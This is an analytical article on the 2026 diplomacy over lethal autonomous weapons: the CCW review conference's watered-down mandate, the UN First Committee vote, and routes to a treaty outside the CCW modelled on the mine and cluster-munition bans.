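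Israel has argued at earlier CCW meetings that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. It also has a practical interest, since Israeli companies make loitering munitions and automated defences.

Ukraine's interest is more urgent because its drones have to work while Russia jams their radio links. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". A treaty that bound Ukraine but not Russia would put it in the same position as the Mine Ban Convention does, and Ukraine has tried to suspend that convention for the duration of the war.

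The main proposal for a binding treaty came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that supporters of a treaty consider the existing laws of war unsuited to automated targeting, because states did not design them for it. Austria also fears that many different national interpretations will undermine the law, and it argues that more discussion cannot resolve what ten years of discussion has not. This last argument is persuasive as far as the legal questions go, since the delegations know each other's arguments well. But the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to accept limits, and renaming the discussions as negotiations would not resolve it.

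Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty soon because armies are already using more autonomy in combat. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its view has gained support among governments. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. In November it counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure of 98 is not directly comparable with the others, because it includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding text, and the campaign did the counting itself.

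### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state can vote on disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution urged the CCW's parties to start negotiating an "instrument" on these weapons. The vote does not show that 163 governments wanted a ban, because the resolution was not binding and an "instrument" can be either a treaty or a voluntary text.

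The CCW's 128 parties, who met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, had to decide whether to negotiate a protocol, which would be legally binding. The seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

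Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the most detailed published account of the week, that a clear majority supported a protocol by 2028. Løvold favours a treaty, and most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, but news agency reports confirm the main points. By Thursday evening, the draft mandate offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegations had also in effect written in the objection that a new treaty would be redundant, with a sentence suggesting that the resulting text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

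On Friday the supporters of a treaty made several concessions. They first accepted a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what the term meant, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol". They then dropped the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

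The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the talks to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. This is the two-tier approach, but its first tier might contain only weapons that are already unlawful.

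The expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and only then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The mandate does not require the text to prohibit anything. Switzerland nevertheless called the conference's result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

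The Swiss view has some merit, because the parties have agreed for the first time to draw up an instrument, whereas earlier mandates covered only elements of one. But the states that blocked a commitment to a treaty in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028 in the same way.

### Consensus or a separate treaty

The CCW's consensus rule lets a government block a new protocol, but a government doesn't need to block one to avoid being bound by it, because each protocol binds only the states that join. The United States could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then stay out. One likely reason to block it instead is that a treaty also puts pressure on states that don't join. Allies that join may refuse to take part in certain operations, and companies may stop making a weapon that many of their customers' governments have banned.

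The CCW's consensus rule has an important advantage, because any text adopted under it has the agreement of the main military powers, which sometimes go on to join. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the amended protocol on mines, though none has joined the Mine Ban Convention. But the CCW has a poor record on new agreements, and its last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

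Supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions avoided the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. Canada's process produced the mine treaty in less than a year. Norway began a similar process after a CCW conference in November 2006 failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. The rules at both final conferences allowed a vote by two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so no single government could block the text, though neither conference needed a vote.

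Negotiating outside the CCW produced stronger treaties, but many of the states that mattered most did not join them. The ICRC credits the Mine Ban Convention with greatly reducing the number of victims. The convention also put some pressure on states that had not joined, including the United States, which restricted its own mines for years. But its largest opponents could return to mines whenever their policy changed, as the United States did in 2025.

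The same problem would probably be worse for autonomous weapons. Most countries that had laid mines could join the ban without giving up a central part of their future forces. But the United States, Russia and China are investing heavily in military autonomy. None of the seven states behind the binding proposal is a comparable military power. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people, which has little chance of being adopted in the CCW, but at first it would mainly bind states that were not planning to build such weapons. It could still affect the weapons' manufacturers and smaller armies that would otherwise buy them from abroad.

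Governments could also use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the adoption of the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. The Assembly also launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The two cases suggest that a majority can produce a treaty this way, but its effect depends on which states join.

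The 163 states that voted for the October 2026 resolution might not form such a majority for autonomous weapons, because the resolution asked for negotiations inside the CCW. Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, China wants the rules developed there, and Russia says discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. A state that voted for the resolution could refuse to join talks outside the CCW if the main military powers boycotted them.

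Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules will now have to look outside the CCW. They can do so without abandoning it. Governments negotiated the cluster munitions treaty while talks on the same weapons continued in the CCW, and most of the states that joined the treaty took part in both. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise start from the expert group's text in separate negotiations, restore the clauses that were removed, and stay in the Geneva talks until 2028 to see what those talks produce by consensus.
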